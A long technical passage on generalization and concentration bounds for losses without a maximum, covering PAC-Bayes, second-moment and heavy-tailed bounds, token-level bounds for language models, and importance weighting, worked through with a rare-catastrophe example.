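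This exponential distribution differs from the running example in how rare extreme losses are. A loss above 3 has a probability of about one in 10 trillion, and a loss above 1,000,000 has a probability of exp(−10,000,000), a decimal with more than four million zeros after the point.

### From averages to other functions of the sample

McDiarmid's inequality, which the bounds for trained predictors rely on, also fails when one case can change the result without limit. Kontorovich replaces the range in it with a "subgaussian diameter". The method needs a distance between cases, an extra ingredient that Wu and Zhang count as a drawback. Draw two independent cases, take the distance between them and give it a random sign. The diameter Δ is the square root of the best variance proxy of the result. If changing one case changes f by at most the distance between the old case and the new one, then

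P(|f − E[f]| > t) ≤ 2exp(−t²/(2nΔ²)).

The standard normal distribution has an infinite range, but its Δ is √2. When Δ is close to the range, the bound is about twice as wide as McDiarmid's.

For a loss of 0 or B, the signed distance is −B, 0 or B. According to *Optimal sub-Gaussian variance proxy for 3-mass distributions* (2025), the best proxy of such a symmetric variable equals its variance if each outer value has a probability of at least one sixth. With p = 10⁻⁷, the outer values have probabilities far below one sixth, and Δ is about 176,000, the same as the Kearns–Saul value of s.

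Kontorovich also derives a stability bound for losses without a maximum, but one term needs correcting. The preprint bounds the expected gap between risk and sample average by ½β²Δ², where β limits how much the loss changes per unit of distance. Converting the loss from kroner to øre would multiply the gap by 100 but this term by 10,000, so the formula cannot be right in general. Replacing a sample point changes the loss by at most β times the distance between the old and new points, which gives βΔ instead.

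Maurer and Pontil cover the heavier, sub-exponential tails. Hold all cases but the i-th fixed, let that one vary, and let kᵢ be the largest sub-exponential norm that the resulting fluctuation of f can have. Then

P(f − E[f] > t) ≤ exp(−t² / (4e²(k₁² + … + kₙ²) + 2e × max kᵢ × t)).

They apply this to linear regression, where a model predicts a number Z from a list of inputs and the loss is the absolute error. Let W be the largest length allowed for the model's list of weights. If n is at least ln(1/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap between risk and sample average is, for every allowed model, at most

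(8/√n) × (W × norm of the inputs' length + norm of Z) × (1 + 2e√(ln(1/δ))).

With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, this is 0.83 times the middle bracket. The bound is useful if both norms are small, and it doesn't require the inputs or Z to have a maximum. But if Z is the cost of a case, which is 1,000,000 with probability 10⁻⁷ and 0 otherwise, the norm of Z alone contributes about 19,000.

### Defending a norm bound

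Every loss with a maximum is sub-Gaussian, with a norm of at most 1.2 × B, so knowing only that a loss is sub-Gaussian does little to establish whether a bound will be useful. That depends on the numerical value of the norm, which is an assumption about losses the tester may never have seen.

Sometimes the way a loss arises supports the assumption. If each loss is the average of 1,000 independent parts between 0 and 1, its range is 1, but by Hoeffding's lemma s is at most 0.016. For machine-learning data, Maurer and Pontil suggest that a measurement often consists of a bounded signal plus noise with a light tail. An engineer who knows the measuring instrument may be able to justify both parts of this description. Neither argument fits a system in which a single fault can raise the loss from 1 to 1,000,000.

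The sample can't supply this missing information. A tester who estimates the sub-exponential norm from 10,000 clean tests will get at most 1.44, because no observed loss exceeds 1. If the catastrophe rate is 10⁻⁷, the true norm is about 43,000 times larger.

Data can refute a norm assumption, however. Koolen, Agrawal and Larsson (*ERCIM News*, 2026) study e-values for this purpose. One of them works because a variance proxy is never below the variance. If s² is a valid proxy, the average squared distance of the losses from the risk, divided by s², has an expected value of at most 1. A large value is therefore evidence against s².

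For a width of 1, the developers in the running example would need s to be at most about 41. A single catastrophe in 10,000 tests would raise this e-value to about 60,000, whatever the risk, and they would have to abandon the assumption. If the assumption were false but the sample contained no catastrophes, the e-value would not reveal the problem.

By the Kearns–Saul formula, an s of 41 also requires a catastrophe rate below about 10^(−130,000,000), far lower than the roughly one in a million that the developers' goal requires.

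## PAC-Bayes bounds for losses without a maximum

A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") includes a penalty for training on the sample that depends on how far training moves the distribution over predictors from one the developers chose before seeing the data, whereas the penalty in a union bound depends on how many predictors the algorithm could have chosen. The derivation of a PAC-Bayes bound uses the loss range in only one step, so other assumptions can replace it.

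### Prior, posterior and the price of choosing

Before seeing the data, the developers choose a prior, which is a probability distribution over the predictors. After training, they choose a second distribution, the posterior, in any way they like. The bound limits the posterior average of the risks, which is the expected loss on a new case when the predictor is drawn at random from the posterior.

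The bound grows with the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior, which is the posterior average of ln(posterior weight / prior weight). If the prior weights a million predictors equally and the posterior selects one, KL is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, the same term as in the union bound. If the posterior instead spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 predictors that did equally well, KL is 6.9. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, warn that the bound is vacuous if the prior gives no weight to a predictor that the algorithm might return, however rarely.

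The guarantee covers the average risk over the posterior, so a single predictor's risk can be much higher than the bound. In the running example, a predictor with a thousandth of the posterior weight and a catastrophe rate of 1 in 100 has a risk of 10,000 but adds only 10 to the average.

### The derivation

Write E_prior and E_post for averages over the prior and the posterior. The change-of-measure inequality states that for any function h of the predictor,

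E_post[h] ≤ KL + ln E_prior[exp(h)].

Multiplying each prior weight by exp(h) and rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives a new distribution. The KL divergence between the posterior and this distribution is KL − E_post[h] + ln E_prior[exp(h)], where KL is the divergence between the posterior and the original prior. A KL divergence is never negative, so E_post[h] ≤ KL + ln E_prior[exp(h)].

The bound then takes three steps:

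1. Choose λ > 0 and set h to λn times the gap between a predictor's risk and its average loss in the sample.
2. Apply Markov's inequality to E_prior[exp(h)]. With probability at least 1 − δ, this quantity is at most 1/δ times its expected value over samples. It doesn't involve the posterior, so one application covers every posterior at once.
3. Swap the order of averaging, which is possible because the prior doesn't depend on the sample. For each predictor, the expected value of exp(h) is then the n-th power of E[exp(λ(risk − loss))].

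The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior,

E_post[risk] ≤ E_post[sample average] + (KL + ln(1/δ) + ln E_prior[(E[exp(λ(risk − loss))])ⁿ]) / (λn).

Nothing so far limits the size of a loss. Casado, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bounds for unbounded losses*, describe the exponential moment in the last term as the main difficulty with unbounded losses, because controlling it requires an assumption about their tails. For losses with range B, Hoeffding's lemma limits the n-th power to exp(nλ²B²/8), and the width becomes

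(KL + ln(1/δ))/(λn) + λB²/8.

The proof requires λ to be chosen before training, but the best λ depends on the KL divergence, which is known only afterward. According to *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2023), two earlier papers overlooked this and optimized λ after seeing the data.

### The bounds for a known range

The two standard bounds avoid the choice of λ. David McAllester's bound, in the form that Casado and colleagues give, has a width of

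B × √((KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)).

The kl form, due to John Langford, Matthias Seeger and Andreas Maurer, is tighter. It uses the same lower-case kl as the bound for a fixed system:

kl(E_post[sample average]/B ‖ E_post[risk]/B) ≤ (KL + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

The derivation of the kl bound sets h to n × kl instead of a multiple of the gap. Maurer showed that the expected value of exp(h) is then at most 2√n when losses lie between 0 and 1 and n ≥ 8. McAllester's bound follows from the kl bound by Pinsker's inequality.

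Suppose now that the developers trained on the 10,000 cases of the running example, with a KL of 10. Selecting one of about 22,000 equally weighted predictors gives this KL. So does moving a neural network's weights a total distance of 4.5 prior standard deviations, if the prior and posterior are Gaussians with the same spread. Suppose also that the sample contains no catastrophes and that the posterior average of the sample losses is 0.1. McAllester's width is then about 30,200, and the kl form gives an upper bound of 1,829.

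Both results are proportional to B. A union bound over 22,000 predictors doesn't contain the factor 2√n, so it would give about 1,299 for the catastrophic part. Catoni's bound, another PAC-Bayes bound for a known range, also avoids this factor if the developers choose its λ in advance, and can reach about 1,300 here.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues proved a version of Catoni's bound that holds for all λ at once and is as tight as the kl form. They also derived a simpler bound from it. With C = B × (KL + ln(2√n/δ))/n, the risk is at most

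sample average + C + √(2 × sample average × C),

where the risk and the sample average are posterior averages. This gives 1,849 in the running example, while two earlier simplifications of the kl form give about 3,660. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* shows that when the sample loss is zero, the correct factor on C is 1, where the earlier formulas had 2.

The range also affects which posterior minimizes the bound. For a fixed λ, it is the Gibbs posterior, which multiplies each prior weight by exp(−λn × sample average). If the developers set λ for Hoeffding's lemma and a KL of 10, λn is about 0.001. A predictor that caused one catastrophe in the sample has an average about 100 higher than the others, but this lowers its weight by only 10 per cent.

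*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that a faster rate of 1/n is possible under a Bernstein-type condition. As with ordinary training, the constant in that condition is B when catastrophes account for the difference between predictors.

### What replaces the range

The table applies one bound from each group to the running example, with KL at 10. The last two rows assume that every predictor has a catastrophe rate of at most 10⁻⁷.

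| Assumption about the predictors | What carries the catastrophe cost | Width |
|---|---|---|
| One range for all, McAllester's form | B | 30,200 |
| One range for all, kl form | B | 1,829 |
| A separate range for each | Prior weight on dangerous predictors (1 in 1,000) | 17,900 |
| A two-sided sub-Gaussian tail | The variance proxy | 11,000 |
| A limit on the second moment | The assumed catastrophe rate, multiplied by B² | 16 |

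Only the first two rows use facts the developers have. The last two require a much stronger statement than the sample supports. If we count catastrophes as yes-or-no events, the kl form bounds their posterior average rate by 0.0018, about 18,000 times the assumed rate.

### A different range for each predictor

*PAC-Bayes Unleashed* (Haddouche, Guedj and colleagues, 2021) lets the range of the loss depend on the predictor. Anyone applying the bound must know a finite maximum loss for each predictor, but these maxima can grow without limit across the class. For example, a fire alarm that rings every night never misses a fire, so its loss cannot exceed the 2,000 kroner charged for a needless call. An alarm that sometimes stays silent has a higher maximum, because a missed fire could cost the whole house.

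Write B_θ for the range of predictor θ. Hoeffding's lemma still applies to each predictor separately, and the width is

(KL + ln(1/δ) + ln E_prior[exp(nλ²B_θ²/8)]) / (λn).

The average over the prior has to be finite, which rules out priors that give too much weight to predictors with large ranges. This average also explains why the width in the table falls only from 25,500 to 17,900 with the best λ for a KL of 10. In that example, predictors that can cause a catastrophe have a thousandth of the prior weight, and all the others have a range of 1. The width stays at 17,900 even if the posterior gives the dangerous predictors no weight.

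Casado and colleagues make the same criticism. The range function affects only the prior term, so it cannot favour a posterior made up of safer predictors. If the developers can identify the dangerous predictors in advance, they should leave those predictors out of the prior, which makes the width of the loss range about 0.025.

For regression, the separate ranges are more useful. In Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, a linear model predicts a number y from d inputs, and the loss is the absolute error. The inputs have length at most M, so a model with large weights can make large errors. The prior on the weights is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the width is at most

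Mσ√((d + 1)/n) × (KL + ln(2/δ) + ½) + Y × √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

where Y is the largest possible size of y. The first term grows only with the square root of d, an improvement on the earlier result of Haddouche and colleagues. With M = σ = 1, d = 99 and the running example's other values, it is 1.42. The weights can be arbitrarily large, but y still needs a maximum. If y is a cost that can reach 1,000,000, the second term is 13,581, which is Hoeffding's two-sided width again.

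Lemire Paquin and colleagues also address the random choice of predictor by bounding the risk of the single predictor whose weights are the posterior average. This adds a term to the bound, which is small if the loss changes smoothly with the prediction. A loss that jumps from 1 to 1,000,000 when a prediction crosses a threshold does not change smoothly.

### A bound on the cumulant generating function

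The next assumption concerns the exponential moment directly. The cumulant generating function (CGF) is the logarithm of E[exp(λ(risk − loss))]. The developers must know a function ψ such that the CGF of every predictor is at most ψ(λ) for all λ from 0 up to some limit. The width is then

(KL + ln(1/δ))/(λn) + ψ(λ)/λ.

A loss with range B satisfies this with ψ(λ) = λ²B²/8, and a loss with variance proxy s² satisfies it with ψ(λ) = λ²s²/2.

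Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues remove the need to guess λ. They round KL up to a whole number k, work out the best λ for each k in advance, and combine the cases with a union bound. One version of their result replaces KL + ln(1/δ) with 1.1 × KL + ln(10eπ²/δ) and lets the developers use the best λ. In the running example, this raises the numerator from 13.0 to 19.6. For sub-Gaussian losses, *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) instead uses a bound on the expected exponential of the squared gap, so λ never has to depend on the data.

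The definition in *More PAC-Bayes bounds* covers only samples whose average is too low, so for catastrophes with a rate of 10⁻⁷, the variance can replace the two-sided proxy, as it did for a fixed system. This reduces the width from the table's 11,000 to about 20.

*Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2023) weakens the requirement further. It requires a constant K with E[exp(λ(risk − loss))] ≤ exp(λ²K) only for λ in a chosen interval, which need not start at zero. For catastrophes with a rate of 10⁻⁷, K must be about 50,000 if the interval starts at zero. If the interval starts at 1, K = 0.1 is enough, and λ = 1 gives a width of about 0.101. But the assumed rate already limits the catastrophic part of the risk to 0.1.

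A single ψ must also cover the worst predictor in the class. Casado and colleagues measured the variance of the loss for image classifiers of the same design and found 2.21 for a well-trained network and 12.6 for one trained on randomly shuffled labels. A ψ that covers both is loose for the well-trained network, which is the one people would use.

Their own bound averages the CGFs over the posterior instead. For each predictor, let Λ(λ) be its CGF and Λ*(a) the largest value of λa − Λ(λ). The Cramér–Chernoff theorem implies that n × Λ*(gap) exceeds any c with probability at most exp(−c), so the expected value of exp((n − 1) × Λ*(gap)) is at most n. Putting (n − 1) × Λ*(gap) into the change-of-measure inequality gives a width equal to the smallest value over λ of

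((KL + ln(n/δ))/(n − 1) + E_post[Λ(λ)]) / λ.

Suppose some predictors in the class have a catastrophe rate of 1 in 1,000, but the average rate over the posterior is 10⁻⁷. A shared ψ based on the second moment gives a width of about 1,980, which is worse than the kl form. Averaging over the posterior gives 21, but the developers can use this smaller width only if they know the catastrophe rates of the predictors they are trying to certify.

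Sub-Gaussian assumptions are still common in 2026 papers. *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (2026) divides the sample into blocks and sums a KL divergence over them. When the loss has no maximum, it assumes the loss is sub-Gaussian. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Learning Partially Observed Stochastic Linear Time-Invariant State-Space Systems* (2026) studies models of systems that change over time, with sub-Gaussian noise and squared-error loss. Its bound has terms that the bounded case lacks, including one for large errors that shrinks like 1/n. A fixed catastrophe rate p leaves a remainder of p × B that does not shrink with more data.

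### A bounded second moment or variance

A limit on the second moment is usually a weaker assumption than a limit on the CGF, since some losses have a finite second moment but no finite CGF. For an upper bound on a nonnegative loss, though, the second moment is enough to control the CGF. The inequality behind Maurer's second-moment bound gives E[exp(λ(risk − loss))] ≤ exp(λ²E[loss²]/2). Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, use this to obtain a width of

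(KL + ln(1/δ))/(λn) + λS/2,

where S is the largest second moment of any predictor. The developers must know S and choose λ before seeing the data. With a catastrophe rate of at most 10⁻⁷, S is about 100,000 and the best λ for a KL of 10 gives the table's width of 16. A wrong guess about KL is not very costly. If KL turns out to be 40, the same λ gives 35, compared with 29 for the best one.

*More PAC-Bayes bounds* contains a version without λ that also uses the observed squared losses. The developers have to choose the units carefully before using it, because the formula adds 1 to a sum of squared losses. The theorem is informative only if this total, multiplied by KL, is at most n. In the original units the product is about 2 million, so the theorem is uninformative for n = 10,000. If the losses are divided by 15, the condition holds and the width, converted back to the original units,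 is about 24.

The variance can be much smaller than the second moment when losses vary little around a high average. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024), in *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*, prove a bound for this case. Let σ² be the largest variance of any predictor, choose γ > 1, and set v = γ × (1.1 × KL + ln(20eπ²√n/δ))/n. If v is below ¼, the posterior average of the risk is at most

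(γ ln(γ/(γ − 1)) × sample average + 2σ√v) / (1 − 2√v).

The developers can choose γ after seeing the data, but they must know σ². Earlier variance bounds contained 1/δ instead of its logarithm, and measured the distance between prior and posterior by the chi-squared divergence, which can be far larger than KL. *A note on generalization bounds* compares the new bound with three older ones for 10,000 cases, a variance of 1, a sample average of 0.025, a chi-squared divergence of 200 and δ = 0.025. The new bound is about 0.17, and the older ones are 0.26, 0.33 and 0.92. At δ = 0.001, the new bound rises only to 0.18, while the older bound that gave 0.26 rises to 1.2.

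In the running example, the variance bound gives about 36. It doesn't improve on the second-moment bound because a rare catastrophe makes the variance and the second moment almost equal.

The same paper also uses truncation to handle heavier tails. It applies a bounded-loss theorem below a threshold and adds an assumed limit on the losses above it.

### Losses with infinite variance

Two papers from October 2026 do not require finite variance. One of them, *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued Lp Correlation Vα*, bounds the gap averaged over samples, using a moment of order q between 1 and 2. The bound shrinks like n^(−(1 − 1/q)), which is slower than 1/√n.

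Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, obtain high-probability bounds for nonnegative losses. They extend a result that Gholamali Aminian published earlier in 2026 for averages of independent losses. For a fixed system and q between 1 and 2, Aminian's width is

(E[loss^q])^(1/q) × ((q/(q − 1)) × ln(1/δ)/n)^((q−1)/q).

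For q = 2 this is Maurer's second-moment bound. Eshima and colleagues prove a counterpart of McDiarmid's inequality and use it to bound the risk of every predictor in an infinite class through the class's Rademacher complexity. Their result is not a PAC-Bayes bound, but Aminian's inequality can be extended to one. For x ≥ 0, exp(−x) is at most 1 − x + x^q/q. This bounds the exponential moment, so KL + ln(1/δ) replaces ln(1/δ) in the width.

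Ignoring ordinary losses, with a catastrophe rate of 10⁻⁷ and a KL of 10, the width is 16 for q = 2, 3.4 for q = 1.5 and 0.29 for q = 1.1. A lower moment gives a tighter bound because, as q approaches 1, the assumed limit on the moment approaches a limit on the expected catastrophic loss, which is the quantity the developers wanted to find.

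## A worked case with language-model prediction loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. The standard loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A probability of ½ gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a million gives 13.8. The loss has no maximum because the model can give the true token a probability arbitrarily close to zero, but developers can create a maximum by changing the model's predictions slightly.

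### Capping the loss by smoothing the predictions

Prediction smoothing mixes the model with a uniform distribution over all V tokens in its vocabulary. If the model gives a token probability p, the smoothed model gives it

(1 − α) × p + α/V,

where α is between 0 and 1. Every token then has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss is at most ln(V/α). For V = 50,000 and α = 0.1, the cap is 13.1 nats. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, used smoothing to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for the training objective of such models. The exact range is ln(1 + (1 − α)V/α), slightly less than the cap, because the smoothed loss can never be quite zero.

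A larger α lowers the cap but worsens good predictions, raising the loss on a token by up to −ln(1 − α). Increasing α from 0.0001 to 0.1 lowers the cap from 20.0 to 13.1 nats and adds at most 0.11 nats to the loss on a token. Increasing it further to 0.5 lowers the cap by only another 1.6 nats, and the added loss can reach 0.69 nats.

Smoothing changes the predictor itself, so the cap applies to the loss it actually incurs. In the running example, by contrast, counting the catastrophic loss of 1,000,000 as 100 does not reduce the harm. The logarithm also keeps the range small, since making the lowest allowed probability a thousand times smaller raises the cap by only 6.9 nats.

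### From documents to tokens

Tokens in a text depend on each other, so Lotfi and colleagues first treated whole documents as the independent cases and defined a document's loss as its average loss per token. They combined Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound, using a prior that gives a larger share of δ to models with shorter compressed descriptions. The bound's width has the same formula as for a finite class, except that the model's compressed size L, measured in nats, replaces the logarithm of the number of predictors, and the sample size is the number of documents.

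A training set has far fewer documents than a large model has parameters, so the model must be compressed severely. For GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, ordinary training gave a bound of 70.76 bits per token. Guessing uniformly gives a loss of log₂ V, or 15.62 bits, and these papers call a bound vacuous if it is no better than that. This test is slightly harder to pass than requiring the bound to be below the largest possible loss, which is above log₂ V. Lotfi and colleagues passed it by training a version with very few trainable parameters, which lowered the bound to 12.12 bits. But that version had a loss of 10.53 bits on held-out text, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary model, and the text it generated was often ungrammatical.

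Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, replaced the count of documents with the much larger count of tokens. They used Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to dependent cases. Given the preceding text, the expected loss on a token minus its actual loss averages zero and lies in an interval of length Δ, the range of the smoothed loss. The step-by-step argument behind McDiarmid's inequality therefore works here too. For n tokens, write

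C = (L + ln(1/δ))/n

for the compressed size per token. The width is then Δ × √(C/2).

With so many tokens, storing each weight of a trained model in a few bits (quantization) compresses the model enough to give a bound better than guessing. For Meta's LLaMA2 models at 2 bits per weight, the bound was 4.28 bits per token with 7 billion parameters and 6.39 with 70 billion, compared with 14.97 for guessing. The larger model had the worse bound because its compressed size was ten times larger while the dataset stayed at 1.2 trillion tokens.

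### Using the variation in the loss

Freedman's inequality improves on Azuma's in the same way Bernstein's improves on Hoeffding's. In the version given in *Polynomial Context-Truncation Sensitivity in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), the main term contains the variance of each step given the past instead of the range. But nobody knows this variance for real text.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, derived a version that needs only observable quantities. Let X be the loss on a token, μ its unknown expected value given the context, and Y a guess at X made before the token appears. For Y they use the average loss that would result if the next token came from the model's own predictions. Suppose X never exceeds Y by as much as Δ, and choose t between 0 and 1/Δ. The proof multiplies together, over all tokens, the factors

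exp(t(μ − Y)) × (1 + t(Y − X)).

The second part is a bet of the kind Waudby-Smith and Ramdas use, with Y in place of the candidate mean. Given the context, its expected value is 1 − u, where u = t(μ − Y). Since (1 − u)eᵘ is never above 1, neither is the expected value of the whole factor. By Ville's inequality, the product stays below 1/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Taking logarithms gives, for a single model fixed in advance,

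average of (μ − X) ≤ ln(1/δ)/(tn) + average of v(t(Y − X))/t,

where v(a) = a − ln(1 + a). For small a, v(a) is about a²/2, so the last term is small when Y predicts the losses well.

The best t depends on the data, so Finzi and colleagues try 1,000 values and pay for the choice with a union bound, which adds a negligible ln(1,000)/n to C. Another union bound covers all the models the code can describe. The width becomes

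ΔC + Σ√C,

where Σ measures the variation in the loss. It is at most about twice the root-mean-square difference between X and Y.

### The gap in numbers

Finzi and colleagues then choose α to balance the cap against the loss of fit. The best value is about C/(1 + C), and the gap between the certified loss and the training loss is at most

C × ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantization gap.

The third term pays for smoothing. The last is the increase in training loss from storing the weights with fewer bits.

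Finzi and colleagues give an example with V = 50,000, 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, which is roughly the best ratio for a fixed amount of computation. C is then 3 × ln 2/20 = 0.104. With Σ and the quantization gap both at 0.1, the four terms are 1.12, 0.03, 0.46 and 0.10 nats, which add up to 1.7. Finzi and colleagues round C up to 1/9 and get 1.8. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound is about 3.8 nats per token, well below the 10.8 nats from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary.

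The table compares this with the range-based bound for the same model at several values of α. Both gaps include the loss of fit and the quantization gap.

| α | Cap on the loss | Largest loss of fit | Gap from Azuma's inequality | Gap from the empirical Freedman inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20.0 | 0.0001 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 15.4 | 0.01 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 13.1 | 0.11 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
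| 0.23 | 12.3 | 0.26 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 11.5 | 0.69 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

At its best α, Azuma's inequality gives a gap of 3.1 nats, nearly twice that of the other bound. (The last column goes as low as 1.6 because √(2C) is slightly larger than the increase in loss from smoothing.) The other bound is smaller because it multiplies the range by C (0.104) instead of √(C/2) (0.228). The smaller C is, the more this helps.

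The bound still depends heavily on the loss range Δ, because ΔC is by far its largest term. The bound is useful only because Δ is about 13. If Δ were 1,000,000 and C stayed the same, ΔC alone would be about 104,000.

### Results on the Pythia models

Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, an open family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters whose training data and intermediate versions are public. For each size, they took the version trained on about 20 tokens per parameter and quantized it to 4 bits. They left out the 12-billion-parameter model because it failed to quantize properly. For the two smallest models, no saved version had the right ratio, so they interpolated.

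The bound improved steadily with model size because the training loss, the quantization gap and Σ all fell. At 4 bits, C is 0.139 for every model, so C × ln V and √(2C) together contribute about 2.0 nats at every size. The fitted curve for Σ levels off at 0.27. The example uses 0.1, but raising it to 0.3 would add only about 0.06 nats to the bound.

Running the models on all their training data would have taken a lot of compute, so Finzi and colleagues estimated the training loss from 10,000 tokens and used Hoeffding's inequality to account for the sampling error. For a loss capped at 13 nats, this adds about 0.2 nats to the bound at δ = 0.01.

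### Shorter descriptions and other work from 2026

Since C dominates the bound, a shorter description of the model helps more than a sharper inequality would. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by how it was trained instead of by its weights. A student model generates candidate batches of training text, and a teacher trained on real data picks one for the student to learn from. Given the student's starting point and the random seed, the list of picks is enough to repeat the training. The number of bits needed to record each pick is roughly the KL divergence between teacher and student, so the description stays short while the two agree.

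For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, this takes about 1 bit per parameter. In the example above, C would fall to 0.035, and the sum of C × ln V and √(2C) would fall from 1.58 to 0.64 nats. The resulting bounds are tighter than those from a hypothetical 4-bit quantization that loses no accuracy. They also tighten as models grow, because larger models need fewer bits per parameter. Finzi and colleagues had predicted this from training curves, but their estimate did not correspond to a valid code. The new guarantee covers the student, not the teacher. Producing the code would usually take far too long, but the bound only requires that it exist.

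*Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) shortens the description differently. It adds up the prior weights of quantized models that have the same loss on every allowed input and bases the description length on the total. It applies the kl bound to the smoothed loss. For six small four-layer models, the bounds were between 0.60 and 0.66 bits per token, compared with 0.63 to 0.67 from compressing each model separately. The guarantee covers only the fixed, finite collection from which the texts were sampled.

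A bound can also be much looser than necessary. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) measures complexity by how many internal features a model uses, and applies a range-based bound with α = 0.5. With 70,000 test sequences, the bound for GPT-2 is 14.84 bits, barely below the 15.62 bits from guessing. The complexity term accounts for about 7 of those 14.84 bits. Because the model is fixed before the test, plain Hoeffding would also apply, with a width of about 0.07 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that Hoeffding would be tighter, but they accept the looser bound because they want to explain generalization as well as certify it.

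Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, prove how fast the risk falls as the number and length of documents grow. They assume that text follows a distribution in which no token is ever extremely unlikely. They point out that real text is different, since most tokens have a negligible chance of coming next.

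### What the token-level bounds certify

The token-level bounds limit the model's average loss when the contexts in the data stay fixed and only the next token is redrawn from the true distribution of text. Lotfi and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't extend to new contexts. They argue that it is still informative because many contexts have several plausible continuations, so memorizing the one in the data would not be enough. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of this average loss had a 97.9 per cent correlation with accuracy on other tasks, though GPT-2 comes in only four sizes.

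The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed and quantized model. In the 3-bit example, the best α is about 0.09, so generating text from the smoothed predictions would mean choosing roughly one token in eleven uniformly at random. This would make the model impractical to deploy, but without smoothing the loss has no upper bound.

The bound does not limit harmful behaviour. The loss measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote, and Finzi and colleagues note that the quality of what the model itself generates may matter more. Dangerous instructions can be as easy to predict as harmless ones. Even failures that raise the loss would be hard to detect if they were rare. With the loss capped at 13 nats, a model that failed completely on one token in a million would raise its average loss by at most 0.000013 nats, far less than the certified gap of 1.8 nats.

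## Reweighting cases by cost or by how often they are sampled

Developers who can't change the loss from a catastrophe can change how often their tests include dangerous cases and correct for this by weighting the results. The importance weight of a case is its probability in deployment divided by its probability of being sampled in testing. A case that is ten times as common in deployment as in the tests has a weight of 10. The sample average of weight × loss is an unbiased estimate of the risk in deployment, because the sampling probability cancels.

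If the loss lies between 0 and B and no weight exceeds M, the weighted loss lies between 0 and M × B. Large weights therefore loosen any bound that depends on the range, though giving small weights to the cases with the largest losses tightens it.

### The largest weight and the second moment

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, study learning from a sample whose distribution differs from that of future cases. A bank, for example, knows which of its borrowers defaulted but has no such data on the applicants it rejected. Their first bound for a fixed system is Hoeffding's with M × B in place of B. In its one-sided form the width is

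M × B × √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Their second bound uses the second moment of the weights, E[w²], which is the average squared weight in the sampling process. It equals the exponential of the second-order Rényi divergence, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. The width is

B × √(2E[w²] × ln(1/δ)/n) + 2MB × ln(1/δ)/(3n).

Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and one kind of case makes up 10 per cent of deployment but only 0.1 per cent of 10,000 tests. Those cases have a weight of 100, and the others about 0.9. At δ = 0.05, the first width is 1.22, which makes the bound vacuous in the strict sense. Because the large weights are rare, E[w²] is only 10.8 and the second width is 0.10. Maurer's second-moment inequality removes the last term for nonnegative losses and gives 0.08.

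The same improvement is possible in randomized experiments, where analysts weight each treated person's outcome by 1/π, and π is the probability of treatment. Freidling (2026), in *Randomization Inference with Concentration Inequalities*, notes that the length of Hoeffding's interval is proportional to 1/(π√n) when π is small. A newer interval by Sandoval and colleagues has length proportional to 1/√(πn), so it is ten times shorter at π = 0.01, ignoring constants.

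### Weights without a maximum

Importance weights often have no maximum. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) calls the assumption of bounded weights "so incredibly restrictive as to be useless". If both distributions are normal with the same spread and slightly different means, the weight grows without limit in one tail. Its second moment is still finite, because the very large weights belong to cases that are extremely unlikely under both distributions.

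For a fixed system, Maurer's inequality then still gives a width that shrinks like 1/√n, if the tester knows an upper bound on the second moment. For a predictor trained on the weighted sample, Cortes and colleagues prove a bound that shrinks like n^(−3/8), apart from logarithmic factors.

The second moment can also be infinite, as it is for normal distributions when the standard deviation in the sample is at most about 0.71 times that in deployment. A few extreme cases then dominate the weighted average. In a small classification task, Cortes and colleagues found that importance weighting worked when this ratio was 0.75, but at 0.3 the error stayed close to 50 per cent even with 5,000 training cases.

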